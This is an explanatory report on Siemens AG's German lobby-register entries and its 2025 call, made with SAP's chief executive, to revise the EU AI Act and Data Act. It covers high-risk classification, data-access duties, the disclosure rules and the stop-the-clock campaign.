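# Siemens's entry in the German lobby register and its 2025 call to revise the EU AI Act

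## Which rules are at issue, and what must lobbyists in Germany disclose?

Siemens AG, the German industrial technology company, declares in a public register that it lobbies the German parliament and government on two EU laws, the AI Act and the Data Act. In July 2025, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch and Christian Klein, the head of the software company SAP, called in the press for the EU to revise its rules on AI.

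Siemens sells factory automation equipment and software, technology for buildings and power grids, and trains. It also owns most of Siemens Healthineers, a listed maker of medical technology. In its register entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the company describes itself as a leader in industrial AI. By this it means applying AI, including generative AI, to real-world tasks using its knowledge of its customers' industries. Typical examples would be software that steers a machine or spots faults on a production line.

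The AI Act concerns Siemens because the company builds AI into products, some of which can injure people when they fail. Its products also generate data while customers use them, and the Data Act gives customers rights over the data that Siemens collects.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. They must also put the system through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law. A third class of systems is subject only to transparency duties. For example, people who talk to a chatbot must be able to know that it is a machine. Most other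 systems face almost no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

An AI system can become high-risk by two routes, both in Article 6. The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page of its online guide to the AI Act, gives the wording from before the 2026 amendment. One route runs through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and the operation of critical infrastructure. The other, Article 6(1), concerns AI in products and matters most to a machine builder. It sets two conditions:

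1. The AI system is meant to serve as a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, and one of the EU product-safety laws in Annex I covers that product.
2. Under that same law, the product must pass a conformity assessment by a third party before it goes on sale or into service.

The conditions must all be met, according to the European Commission's guidance. For example, an AI system that halts an industrial press when a hand comes too close is clearly a safety component, but it is high-risk only if machinery law requires an outside assessor, rather than the manufacturer, to check the product. Software that only plans the maintenance of the same press would usually fail the first condition. It might still meet that condition if a missed repair could endanger people or property, because the original Article 3(14) also counted as a safety component anything whose failure creates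 such a danger.

Only the Annex III route has an exemption. A provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must then document that assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify. A manufacturer whose product meets both conditions of Article 6(1) cannot avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its AI is harmless.

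*Recital 50* of the AI Act names the main product types covered by the sectoral laws in Annex I: machinery, toys, lifts, radio and pressure equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among others. The annex has two sections. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) describe the laws in Section A as based on the New Legislative Framework. This is the EU's common template for product law, in which legislation sets the essential requirements and technical standards supply the detail. Machinery and medical devices were both in Section A in the 2024 text. The AI Act's duties apply directly to high-risk AI in Section A products, on top of the sectoral law. Article 8(2) reduces the overlap somewhat by letting manufacturers include the AI Act's tests and paperwork in the procedures they already follow.

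Section B covers older or separately organised regimes, including those for cars, aircraft and railways. For these products, the AI Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk duties into account when it writes new technical rules under the sectoral law, rather than binding manufacturers directly. The 2026 wording of Article 2(2), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps this arrangement and applies only a handful of the AI Act's articles to Section B products. For Siemens, AI in a train and AI in a factory machine could therefore start out under different regimes, even if the software were similar. A company that wanted relief from the AI Act had reason to care which section its products were in, regardless of when its rules took effect.

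The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules were to apply in stages. Under the original Article 113, the bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most of the rest, including the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, was to apply from 2 August 2026, and the duties for AI in products under Article 6(1) from 2 August 2027. Lawmakers later moved the high-risk dates. When Busch and Klein spoke in July 2025, no high-risk duties yet applied to either company, and those for products were two years away.

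Companies also had to prepare without official guidance. Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of AI systems that are and are not high-risk. In May 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft.

### The Data Act

The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, governs data that industrial AI relies on, though it is not specifically about AI. The relevant parts are Chapter II, on access to data from connected products, and Chapter VI, on switching between cloud providers.

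Article 2 of the EU Data Act defines a connected product as an item that collects data about its use or surroundings and can communicate them. This covers both networked machine tools and smart watches. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the product. The data holder, often the manufacturer, is the party with the right or duty to use the data and make them available.

Chapter II requires manufacturers to design connected products so that users can access the data easily and free of charge, directly from the product where relevant and technically feasible. Where direct access is impossible, the data holder must supply on request whatever data it can obtain without disproportionate effort, in the same quality as it has itself and, where feasible, in real time. The user can also have the data sent to a third party. For example, a factory owner could have a motor's readings sent to an independent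 repair firm, and the manufacturer could charge that firm reasonable compensation but could not charge the owner. Under Article 4(13), a data holder may use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user, so a manufacturer that wants to train AI on readings from its customers' machines needs their agreement.

Manufacturers object that such data can give away how a product works. The Data Act offers them some protection:

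- Before releasing trade secrets, the holder can insist on confidentiality measures, and can withhold the data if the user will not agree to them or does not keep to them.
- Even where the user has taken such measures, the holder can refuse a particular request if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely. This is for exceptional circumstances, and the holder must justify the refusal in writing and notify the authorities.
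- The user may not use the data to develop a competing connected product.

How well this works is debatable. The holder bears the burden of proof for each request, and a ban on copying helps only if the holder can detect the copying. But a broader right to refuse could leave users' right of access with little effect, since the manufacturer knows best what the data contain and would be deciding whether its own refusal was justified.

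Chapter VI covers "data processing services", essentially cloud computing. Providers must remove the commercial, technical and contractual obstacles that keep customers from leaving. The contract must let a customer start a switch with at most two months' notice and, as a rule, complete it within a further 30 days. If the 30-day limit is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why and may take up to seven months. These rules can affect an industrial company both as a customer of the large cloud firms and, if it hosts services for its own customers, as a provider.

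Most of the Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, two months after Busch and Klein spoke out. Article 50 gave manufacturers an extra year to meet the design duty, which applies only to products placed on the market after 12 September 2026. Since January 2024, cloud providers have been allowed to charge customers no more than the direct costs of switching to another provider, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all.

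### The lobby register law

Both are EU laws, but companies also lobby on EU legislation in Berlin because the German government votes on it in the Council, where the member states are represented. The Bundestag's *Konsolidierte Fassung des Lobbyregistergesetzes (LobbyRG)* (2024), the consolidated text of the lobby register statute, defines lobbying as any contact that aims to influence, directly or indirectly, the decisions of the Bundestag or the federal government. A registrant must list an EU law if it lobbies German officeholders about it, but the statute does not cover its contacts with the Commission or members of the European Parliament.

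Anyone who lobbies must register if the lobbying meets any one of five conditions: it is regular, is meant to last, is done as a practice for others, is commissioned for payment, or has involved more than 30 contacts in the past three months. Lobbying probably counts as regular from the third contact, according to the *Handbuch für Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertreter zur Eintragung in das Lobbyregister*, the Bundestag's manual for registrants (Heyer, Meyer zu Heringdorf and colleagues, 2024). The statute exempts some activities, such as answering an official's specific request for information. But a company that must register anyway must in principle report all its lobbying, including activities that would otherwise be exempt, according to the same manual.

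Heyer and colleagues explain that each company in a corporate group registers for itself if it lobbies independently. If one company lobbies for the whole group, only that company registers, and it must include what the others spent on the joint effort. Trade associations also have their own entries, and a company does not become an association's client just by being a member. Siemens AG's entry can therefore leave out lobbying that a subsidiary or an association does in its own name.

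The register opened in January 2022 and at first contained little information about what lobbyists wanted. The first manual, *Handbuch für Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertreter zur Eintragung in das Lobbyregister* (Heyer, Maß and colleagues, 2022), treated naming specific bills as optional. A reform that took effect on 1 March 2024 required lobbyists to name regulatory projects and upload the main statements on them. It also extended the rules down one level in the ministries, to cover contacts with heads of unit. The reform bill had set out these aims (Bundestag, 2023). Existing registrants had until 30 June 2024 to update their entries to meet the new rules.

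The watchdog group LobbyControl thought the bill covered too few officials. The governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to include the desk officers below the heads of unit, but the bill left them out. This omission matters because desk officers often do the drafting.

A company's entry must now contain the following, under section 3 of the Bundestag's consolidated text:

| Subject | What the registrant must state |
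|---|---|
| Money | Yearly spending on lobbying, in steps of €10,000; main sources of funding; larger public grants; annual accounts |
| Staff | Names of those who lobby more than occasionally, and any federal political or administrative post they held in the past five years; separately, the number of lobbying staff in full-time equivalents |
| Regulatory projects | Each current, planned or desired German or EU rule on which it lobbies |
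| Statements | The text of fundamental position papers and expert reports on those projects, with the date and the type of recipient |

The staff figure leaves out employees who spend less than a tenth of their time on lobbying and relies on estimates for the others, so a company can name dozens of lobbyists and still report a staff of two or three. The spending figure is a single total. The statute does not require a company that lobbies for itself to break this total down by project, so readers cannot learn from it what the company spent on the AI Act.

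The duty to publish statements also has limits. The statute covers "fundamental" papers, chiefly those with the main arguments or positions on a specific project, and exempts papers that are published anyway through a formal consultation. *Lobbying*, by a journalist for heise online, overstates the duty by saying that statements sent to government or parliament must always appear in the register. The register lists recipients only in abstract form, without officials' names. A lobbyist who makes an argument only orally has no statement to upload, but the project must still be in the entry.

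Registrants must enter a new regulatory project without delay and a new statement by the end of the quarter. They have six months after the end of their financial year to update the figures on money and staff, and must then confirm that the whole entry is correct. For Siemens, whose year ends on 30 September, that means the end of March. When a registrant changes its entry, the old version stays public for 18 months. Projects and statements remain visible for eight years after their removal, as the Bundestag's guide for readers, *Suchen und Finden im Lobbyregister* (2026), also notes. Readers can therefore check later what a company was asking for while a law was under negotiation.

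Registrants alone are responsible for what they enter. The Bundestag's administration monitors the register and can demand evidence when an entry looks wrong. An incorrect, incomplete or late entry can bring a fine of up to €50,000, or up to €20,000 if the registrant was negligent. Neither fine is much of a deterrent for a company of Siemens's size, and the embarrassment of a public finding may deter it more.

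The entry shows that a company lobbies on a law, and perhaps which arguments it uses, but it need not show whom the company's people met, when, or how often. Contacts that the officeholder initiates do not count as lobbying contacts, according to Heyer and colleagues. Nor do publications and statements for the general public, unless they expressly address the politicians or officials whom the statute covers. A chief executive who criticises a law in a newspaper interview therefore normally does not have to report the interview, even if the company's lobbyists are making the same case in the ministries.

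## What does Siemens's register entry show, and what does it leave out?

Siemens AG has been in the lobby register since February 2022, under the number R001875. Two versions of its entry matter most here. The Lobbyregister's *Siemens AG* (2025) was in force from 7 July to 15 September 2025, and Busch and Klein gave their interview during that period. The Lobbyregister's *Siemens AG* (2026) took effect on 24 August 2026.

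| | Version of 7 July 2025 | Version of 24 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial year covered | October 2023 to September 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Spending on lobbying | €980,001 to €990,000 | €1,200,001 to €1,210,000 |
| Lobbying staff (full-time equivalents) | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| Named lobbyists | 36 | 37 |
| Regulatory projects | 31 | 35 |
| Memberships | 36 | 39 |
| Public grants | 11, worth about €31.3 million | 14, worth about €37.4 million |

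Siemens also rewrote its description of itself. The 2025 version does not mention AI, but in the 2026 version Siemens calls itself a leader in industrial AI. The new wording probably reflects its marketing more than any change in its lobbying.

### Spending and staff

Declared spending rose by about 22%, or roughly €220,000, from one year to the next. The register gives spending only in bands, so the true increase could be between 21% and 23.5%.

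The single total covers every subject, so nobody can tell whether any of the increase went to AI. Siemens's 35 projects cover subjects including the constitutional limit on public debt, working hours, sanctions against Russia and a ban on a greenhouse gas in electrical switchgear. The year to September 2025 also included a federal election and coalition talks, for which Siemens drew up a general policy programme. The election and talks could explain the extra spending just as well as the AI Act could.

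Siemens's spending had fallen before this rise. In the year to September 2022 it was between €1,140,001 and €1,150,000, according to a February 2024 version of the entry, the Lobbyregister's *Siemens AG* (2024). The following year it was no more than €980,000, according to an August 2024 version, also titled *Siemens AG* (2024). The latest figure is only about 5% higher than the one for 2021/22, when the AI Act was still a draft.

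Neither version covers the year from October 2025 to September 2026, and Siemens's spending for that year is not due in the register until the end of March 2027. This is the most interesting year because the European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act and to data laws, on 19 November 2025, and lawmakers negotiated over it in 2026.

Most of the 37 named lobbyists evidently have other main jobs. They include all seven members of the managing board, among them Busch, who criticised the AI Act in the press. Spending comes to about €480,000 per full-time equivalent, far more than a typical salary. Board members' time or costs other than pay probably account for much of it.

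In February 2024, Siemens listed ten employees as lobbyists and named its board members only as legal representatives. By August 2024, the list of lobbyists had 25 names, including five board members. The stricter rules of March 2024 came between those two versions, so the increase may have more to do with disclosure than with hiring. The entry does not link lobbyists to projects, so it doesn't show who worked on the AI Act.

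### The projects on the AI Act and the Data Act

Siemens filed its AI Act project, RV0008667, on 28 June 2024, two days before the deadline for existing registrants. The project's title, *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des EU AI Act* (Lobbyregister, 2024), means "innovation-friendly implementation of the EU AI Act". Siemens used the description field only to repeat the title and add that implementation should also be business-friendly. It assigned the project to four policy areas (data protection and information security, digitalisation, EU legislation, and industrial policy) and attached no statement.

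The wording was the same in July 2025, in March 2026 (Lobbyregister, *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des EU AI Act*, 2026) and in August 2026, and there was still no statement.

"Implementation" is vague and could refer to the German law on supervising AI, the Commission's guidelines or the technical standards. The word also fits poorly with the chief executive's wish for the EU to revise the AI Act itself, though a revision could arguably make the law friendlier to innovation. The project names no article of the AI Act and does not mention high-risk systems, machinery or deadlines.

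Siemens was more open about the Data Act. It filed project RV0008668 on the same day in June 2024, and the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen an der Verordnung über harmonisierte Vorschriften für einen fairen Datenzugang* (2026) shows from the title onwards that the company wanted changes to the law. It asked for comprehensive protection of trade secrets and better conditions for voluntary, sector-specific data sharing. Siemens did not propose any wording, but the direction of its request is clear because Chapter II of the Data Act makes sharing compulsory across sectors. In August 2026, this project's text was also unchanged and it had no statement. By then Siemens had added a separate Data Act project with a 12-page paper from June 2026 attached, but no new one on the AI Act.

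Siemens described a third project from the same period in more detail, still in only a few lines. On the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, it asked for longer transition periods, an exemption for spare parts and special rules to favour digital business models. A reader can compare each of these requests with the final law, but the AI Act project contains no requests that can be checked this way.

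Only six of the 35 projects in the August 2026 entry have a statement, so the missing one on the AI Act is not unusual. Siemens may have made its case orally, left the written work to its associations, or sent only papers that do not count as "fundamental" under the statute. All of this would be legal, and the entry does not show which explanation is right.

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, discloses more. Its entry includes a project on adapting the AI Act, with a 19-page statement and a list of its recipients. Siemens is a member of Bitkom, but many software and internet companies are too, so the statement does not prove what Siemens itself wanted.

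### The ten-point plan

Siemens's bluntest demand on the AI Act is also in the register, but in a different project. In March 2025, after the federal election, the company published Siemens' *10 Punkte-Plan Industrie der Zukunft* (2025), a programme for the government that was to hold office until 2029. The short version on its website makes these ten requests:

1. Cut bureaucracy, regulate less and digitalise public administration.
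2. Make energy prices competitive, for example by lowering the electricity tax to the EU minimum.
3. Support selected new technologies, and raise spending on research and development to 3.5% of GDP.
4. Modernise infrastructure with public and private capital.
5. Give people more incentives to work, and limit working time by the week.
6. Lower corporate taxes substantially.
7. Raise the defence budget permanently to more than 3% of GDP.
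8. Conclude trade agreements without overloading them with other political goals.
9. Keep climate policy pragmatic and open to different technologies, with a single European carbon price.
10. Complete the EU's single market and build a deeper European capital market.

Siemens's first request under the first point is a moratorium on European rules that hold back innovation, such as the AI Act, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the same point, Siemens also asks for legal certainty in the use of data and AI, and for an end to "gold-plating", the practice of adding national requirements to EU law.

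The demand is a single line in the short version. Siemens does not specify how long the moratorium should last or whether it should also suspend rules that already applied, such as the AI Act's bans. The moratorium would have covered EU regulations, so the German government could only have pressed the Commission and the other member states to suspend them.

According to the Lobbyregister, Siemens sent the plan on 31 March 2025. It went to the parliamentary groups and members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery, and the ministries for foreign affairs, finance, defence, labour, research, digital affairs and transport, and the economy. Few papers in the entry went to as many recipients. But the AI Act was only a small part of the plan, and the list of recipients does not show whether anyone discussed that part with Siemens.

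The register holds a 13-page version of the plan, attached to a separate project called "Siemens 10 Punkte-Plan Industrie der Zukunft". Siemens assigned this project to one policy area, industrial policy. Its description mentions energy, technology, foreign trade and infrastructure, but none of the three EU laws. The AI Act project contains no statement and no reference to the plan. Filtering the register by "digitalisation" brings up the AI Act project but not the plan. A reader would probably find both only by looking through the whole entry or searching under industrial policy.

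A general heading was a reasonable choice for a plan that covers ten policy areas, so it doesn't show that Siemens was hiding the demand. Siemens also notes in the project that it published the paper in line with a circular of 14 April 2025, presumably guidance from the register's administrators. The company promoted the plan openly on its website, where the *Government Affairs* page presents it as Busch's economic agenda.

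Even so, the AI Act project gave an incomplete picture. Siemens updated its entry on 31 March 2025, the same day it sent out the plan. This was probably a coincidence, as the annual update was due by the end of March. But Siemens was then asking ministries to help suspend the AI Act, while its project on that law still referred only to "innovation-friendly implementation".

### Associations, former officials and public grants

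German companies do much of their lobbying through trade associations. The August 2026 version of Siemens's entry in the Lobbyregister lists 39 memberships. The three most relevant to industrial AI are Bitkom, ZVEI (for the electrical and digital industry) and VDMA (for makers of machinery and industrial plant). Siemens also belongs to the car industry's association and to business groups close to the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens.

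The entry does not show how much say Siemens has in the positions of the associations it belongs to, or what it pays them in dues. The €0 listed under membership fees refers to fees that a registrant receives from its own members, and Siemens, as a company, has no members.

Three of the lobbyists listed in the July 2025 version of the entry had worked for the federal government. One had been a deputising head of unit in the Chancellery or an agency under it until August 2023. The second had been a desk officer in the finance ministry or an agency under it until December 2021, and the third had been an official in the development ministry or an agency under it until February 2019. In August 2026 the entry still listed the third person but no longer mentioned the former post. The rules allow this because the five-year disclosure period had run out.

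Such people know how ministries work and may still know former colleagues there. But none of the three job descriptions mentions AI or digital policy, and nothing in the entry indicates that any of these people lobbied on the AI Act.

The public grants are easy to misread. In the year to September 2025 Siemens received 14 of them, and their bands add up to between €37.3 million and €37.5 million, about 31 times what it spent on lobbying. This is money that public bodies paid to Siemens, mostly for research. The largest sums were:

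- about €14.9 million from the economy ministry, for research and development;
- about €9.7 million through VDI Technologiezentrum, which the entry classes as a federal public body, for projects that include digital models of car factories;
- about €7.7 million from the research ministry, also for research and development;
- about €3.5 million from the state-owned bank KfW, for an energy-efficient building.

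One grant from Berlin paid for cleaning up groundwater. AI is mentioned by name in only one grant, roughly €330,000 from Bavaria's economy ministry for several projects, including the use of AI to analyse industrial processes. The two largest ministry grants may also have funded AI, but Siemens refers readers to the federal government's funding catalogue for details.

The statute requires companies to disclose grants so that the public can see when a lobbyist also depends on the state for money. This is relevant to Siemens's projects on research funding, in which it asks for programmes that suit industry better, but has little relevance to the AI Act.

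### Subsidiaries and other registers

Siemens Mobility, the subsidiary that makes trains and railway technology, has its own entry, the Lobbyregister's *Siemens Mobility GmbH* (2026). In February 2024 Siemens AG named Siemens Mobility as a client for which it lobbied, so Siemens AG's spending for 2021/22 may include work on railways. In July 2025 Siemens AG still declared that it lobbied partly on behalf of others, but listed no clients. By August 2026 it had removed that statement.

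Between the two versions, Siemens AG also deleted health from its list of policy areas. Lobbying on AI in medical devices, where the AI Act matters a great deal, is therefore more likely to be done under the name of Siemens Healthineers.

Bavaria also keeps a separate lobby register for state politics. The Bayerischer Landtag's *Auszug aus dem Bayerischen Lobbyregister* (2025) shows that Siemens AG has been in it since December 2021.

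The largest gap is lobbying in Brussels, where officials drafted both laws. Lobbyists there use the EU Transparency Register, and the website LobbyFacts republishes its data. But LobbyFacts warns on its page *Siemens AG (SAG)* that the figures may be out of date because the EU register changed its format in September 2021. It advises readers to look up the cost in the EU register itself, so the page is not a reliable source for a current figure.

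More information is available on Siemens's medical subsidiary, though it is also dated. LobbyFacts' *Siemens Healthineers AG (SHS)* puts the company's EU lobbying costs at €700,000 to €799,999 for the year to September 2023, with the equivalent of four full-time lobbying staff and 11 high-level meetings at the European Commission. Healthineers declared more lobbying staff in Brussels than Siemens AG did in Berlin, which suggests that the German entry covers only a modest part of the group's lobbying.

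The Brussels and Berlin figures can't be meaningfully added together or ranked, because they cover different companies and different officials. The German register uses €10,000 bands, while the Healthineers figure uses a €100,000 band, so a change the size of Siemens AG's latest rise would be hard to measure precisely in the EU data. Some work could also be counted twice. The paper on the Data Act that Siemens sent to the Chancellery in June 2026 is in English and deals with a Commission proposal. If the company also used it in Brussels, part of the cost of writing it could appear in both registers.

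## What did Busch and Klein ask for in July 2025, and was it a call to stop the clock?

In mid-July 2025, Roland Busch of Siemens and Christian Klein of SAP told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in a joint interview that the EU should revise its rules on AI. Dozens of other companies had just asked the EU to "stop the clock", meaning delay the rules. Busch said he had declined to sign such a letter because it did not go far enough.

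### The interview

Most English accounts of the interview are based on a Reuters summary published on 13 July, *Siemens and SAP call for EU to revise its AI regulations* (Revill, 2025). Busch and Klein both said that the current rules stifle innovation and that Europe needs a new framework. Busch was harsher. He called the AI Act a key reason why Europe is lagging, and said that overlapping and sometimes contradictory regulations were holding back progress. He also used the word "toxic", but about the Data Act and its effect on digital business models, not the AI Act.

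Klein talked mostly about infrastructure. He warned against copying the United States by pouring money into data centres, and said that a shortage of them was not Europe's main problem. According to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*, he thought Stargate, the American data-centre programme, made sense for developing large language models, but said SAP knew of no customer whose AI project had stalled for lack of computing capacity. Klein made a similar argument to Bloomberg on 13 July. PPC Land quotes him as saying that Europe does not have the American demand for chips, because it has fewer companies training large models.

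Both executives wanted the EU to reform its data rules before it invested in data centres. Busch said Europe was sitting on "a treasure trove of data" that it could not yet use. A week later he told Bloomberg TV that German industry had "a massive amount of data" to use for AI (Gallu and Crook, 2025, *Siemens CEO says Germany has big industrial data set for AI push*). Putting data rules first suits both companies, which sell software that works on their customers' data. It may still be right, but the experience of SAP's customers is weak evidence about what European developers of large models need.

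SAP had already taken a stronger position in writing than "toxic". It sought the suspension, revision or abolition of the Data Act in a project filed in June 2024, the Lobbyregister's *Data Act der Europäischen Union* (2024). It objected particularly to the rules on switching cloud providers and on sharing data between businesses. The wording was the same in February 2025, five months before the interview.

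Busch's claim that the AI Act was a key reason for Europe's lag is hard to test. Neither the Act's high-risk duties nor the Data Act applied yet, so only preparing for them could have slowed companies down. A company designing a machine in 2025 for sale in late 2027 had to plan for the AI Act without final guidelines or standards. That is a real burden, but Europe was behind the United States in AI well before the law existed. Neither Revill nor osna.fm reports that Busch named a product Siemens had delayed or dropped because of the Act.

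Several websites got the interview wrong. The Mainstream's *Siemens and SAP CEOs Urge EU to Revise AI Act* describes it as a joint letter to EU policymakers, with general-purpose AI as its main concern. Osna.fm calls it a commentary by the two men. Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* puts quotation marks around Reuters's paraphrases, so words quoted as Busch's may not be his own.

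### The campaign to stop the clock

Governments were discussing a delay before the big companies' letters appeared. On 6 June 2025 Poland, which then chaired the Council, promoted a stop-the-clock mechanism for parts of the AI Act at a ministers' meeting in Luxembourg. The Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, did not rule it out, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*.

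On 26 June the trade association CCIA Europe called on European leaders to halt implementation temporarily. Agence Europe's *AI Act* describes its members as large, mainly American digital companies, and Reuters names Alphabet, Meta and Apple among them. The association complained about timing, because duties for general-purpose models were to start on 2 August and some of the accompanying guidance, due in May, was late. But CCIA Europe (2025) also wanted the Commission to "pause and simplify", so even this call was not purely about dates.

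Dozens of European start-ups, including Synthesia and Lovable, then published a letter asking for a pause, and BeBeez reports that the heads of larger European companies published theirs a few days later. The second letter, out by 3 July, came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst. Its signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, to give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules. They did not object to regulating AI as such.

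The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period" (transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025). He explained that Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into law and the Commission had to enforce them. That was true, but the Commission can also propose changing a law, and Regnier mentioned a simplification package planned for later in the year.

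A journalist at the briefing reminded Regnier that Virkkunen had just promised to decide within weeks whether to stop the clock, depending on whether the technical standards were ready, and that nobody expected them before summer 2026. Regnier replied that the standards would be ready when they were ready. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* likewise reported that Virkkunen would decide by the end of August if standards and guidelines were late.

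The campaign's opponents were the next to respond publicly. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), dated 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts urged the Commission neither to delay the law nor to reopen it. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and the other signatories included the consumer organisation BEUC, Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch. The signatories opposed both what the campaign wanted and what Busch and Klein would ask for in their interview a few days later.

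In September Yvo Volman, a Commission official, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). That wording did not rule out delaying parts of the law, and two months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus.

### Which letter did Busch refuse to sign?

Revill writes that Alphabet, Meta and other companies had asked Brussels for a postponement and that Busch declined to sign "their letter". Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* mentions a request from 46 European chief executives and then a letter from companies including Google and Meta, and says Busch refused to sign the Google and Meta letter. Osna.fm refers only to a letter from various industry representatives.

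The Champions letter does not fit Revill's description, because neither Alphabet nor Meta signed it. RCR Wireless printed an early list of 50 signatories, and the initiative's own page now has 58. Siemens AG and SAP are on neither list. Siemens Energy is on both, and its chief executive, Christian Bruch, signed for it. Siemens spun off Siemens Energy, which makes turbines and grid equipment, in 2020, and the company has its own management and stock-market listing. Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, shortened the name to "Siemens", which could lead readers to think that Busch had signed the letter.

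Even so, the Champions letter is probably the one he meant. It was addressed to the Commission, the heads of large European companies signed it, and it appeared ten days before the interview. Alphabet and Meta had pressed for a delay through CCIA Europe, but the association's call was a press statement by its own staff, not a letter that chief executives could sign. The mix-up may have started with Reuters' *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* (2025), which names Alphabet and Meta in the same sentence as two Champions signatories, Mistral and ASML, when listing companies that had urged a delay. A separate letter involving Alphabet and Meta may have circulated, so the identification is an inference.

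Busch apparently did not refuse out of a general objection to open letters. In June 2023, more than 150 executives signed one against the draft AI Act, and Fortune (2023) lists the chief executive of Siemens among them, alongside Meta's chief AI scientist.

### Postponement, moratorium or revision

Three demands were in circulation in 2025, and press reports often blurred them.

| Demand | What would happen to the AI Act | Siemens's position by July 2025 |
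|---|---|---|
| Postponement | The text stays the same, but duties start later | Busch declined to sign a letter asking for this |
| Moratorium | The EU suspends the rules, possibly including those already in force | Siemens asked for one in its ten-point plan of March 2025 |
| Revision | The EU changes the duties, or which systems they cover | Busch asked for this in the interview |

The second and third rows look inconsistent with the first, because a company that had asked for a moratorium in March might have been expected to welcome a two-year delay in July. Osna.fm gives the fullest version of Busch's reasoning, which explains most of the apparent inconsistency. He did not want the EU to pause and later bring in a stricter version of the same law, and he insisted on substantive changes in the meantime. He therefore objected only to a pause without such changes.

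The Champions signatories also wanted simplification, so they disagreed with Busch less than the headlines suggested. They were precise about the delay, which mattered less to Busch, but both they and Busch were vague about what should change. None of the reports mentions a specific article he wanted to amend, and Siemens's entry in the Lobbyregister still asked only for "innovation-friendly" implementation.

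The companies' different deadlines probably explain some of this. Mistral develops general-purpose models, and its new duties were less than a month away when it signed. The high-risk duties for AI in machines were not due until August 2027. A delay would have given Siemens more time, but only a revision could have kept its machines from falling under two sets of rules.

### Double regulation, with an example

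A factory robot might use two AI systems. One monitors a camera feed and stops the robot's arm when a worker steps into its path. The other uses motor vibrations to predict when a bearing will wear out. The 2024 wording of Article 6(1) treats them very differently.

| | Camera system | Maintenance software |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a safety component of a product under an Annex I law? | Yes: a failure could injure someone, and machinery law covers the robot | Usually not: a failure costs production time |
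| Does that law require a third-party assessment? | Probably | The first answer already settles the matter |
| Result | Probably high-risk | Not high-risk |

The word "probably" is needed because of the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. It requires an outside assessor for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Lawyers can argue about whether this includes a camera system that stops learning before it leaves the factory. If it does not, the manufacturer may be allowed to do its own assessment. The system would then not be classed as high-risk, even though a failure would be just as dangerous.

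The maintenance software would be closer to high-risk if it monitored the brake that holds up the arm, because a missed fault could then hurt someone. Even then, it would be high-risk only if machinery law also required an outside assessor for it.

Machinery law and the AI Act do overlap for the camera system. Machinery law already requires a risk assessment and technical documentation, and the AI Act requires its own versions of both, though the manufacturer can combine the paperwork. The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to ensure that self-evolving safety systems record data on their safety decisions and that these data are kept for a year, while the AI Act sets a general minimum of six months for logs. Keeping everything for a year would satisfy both laws, so their record-keeping rules overlap but don't conflict.

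The AI Act adds some new and useful rules. A camera system trained only on pictures of well-lit workshops may miss a worker in poor light. The AI Act has detailed rules on training data for this sort of problem, and machinery law has no equivalent. The maintenance software faces almost no duties under the AI Act, though its maker may have to spend time establishing that. Busch's complaint about overlapping rules is therefore much stronger for AI that keeps people safe than for industrial AI in general.

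In June 2025 ZVEI, one of Siemens's trade associations, argued for leaving industrial AI to sectoral law. This would give a machine builder one main set of rules, written for machines and applied by assessors who know them. But somebody would have to add whatever the sectoral law lacks, such as rules on training data. Until then, a camera system like the one above would face weaker requirements than the AI Act would have imposed. ZVEI's position is close to what Busch seems to have wanted but, like Bitkom's statement, it does not prove what Siemens itself asked for.

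Later that year the argument about overlap gained some research support. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) combined a legal analysis with an interview study by Costas of how the rules overlap in practice. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published a version after the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus. Interviews are better at showing where companies get stuck than what the overlap costs, and people who must comply with a law have some reason to describe it as burdensome. A Robert Kilian also signed the Champions letter for the German AI Association. If he is the same person, as seems likely, one of the paper's three authors had already taken a side on delay.

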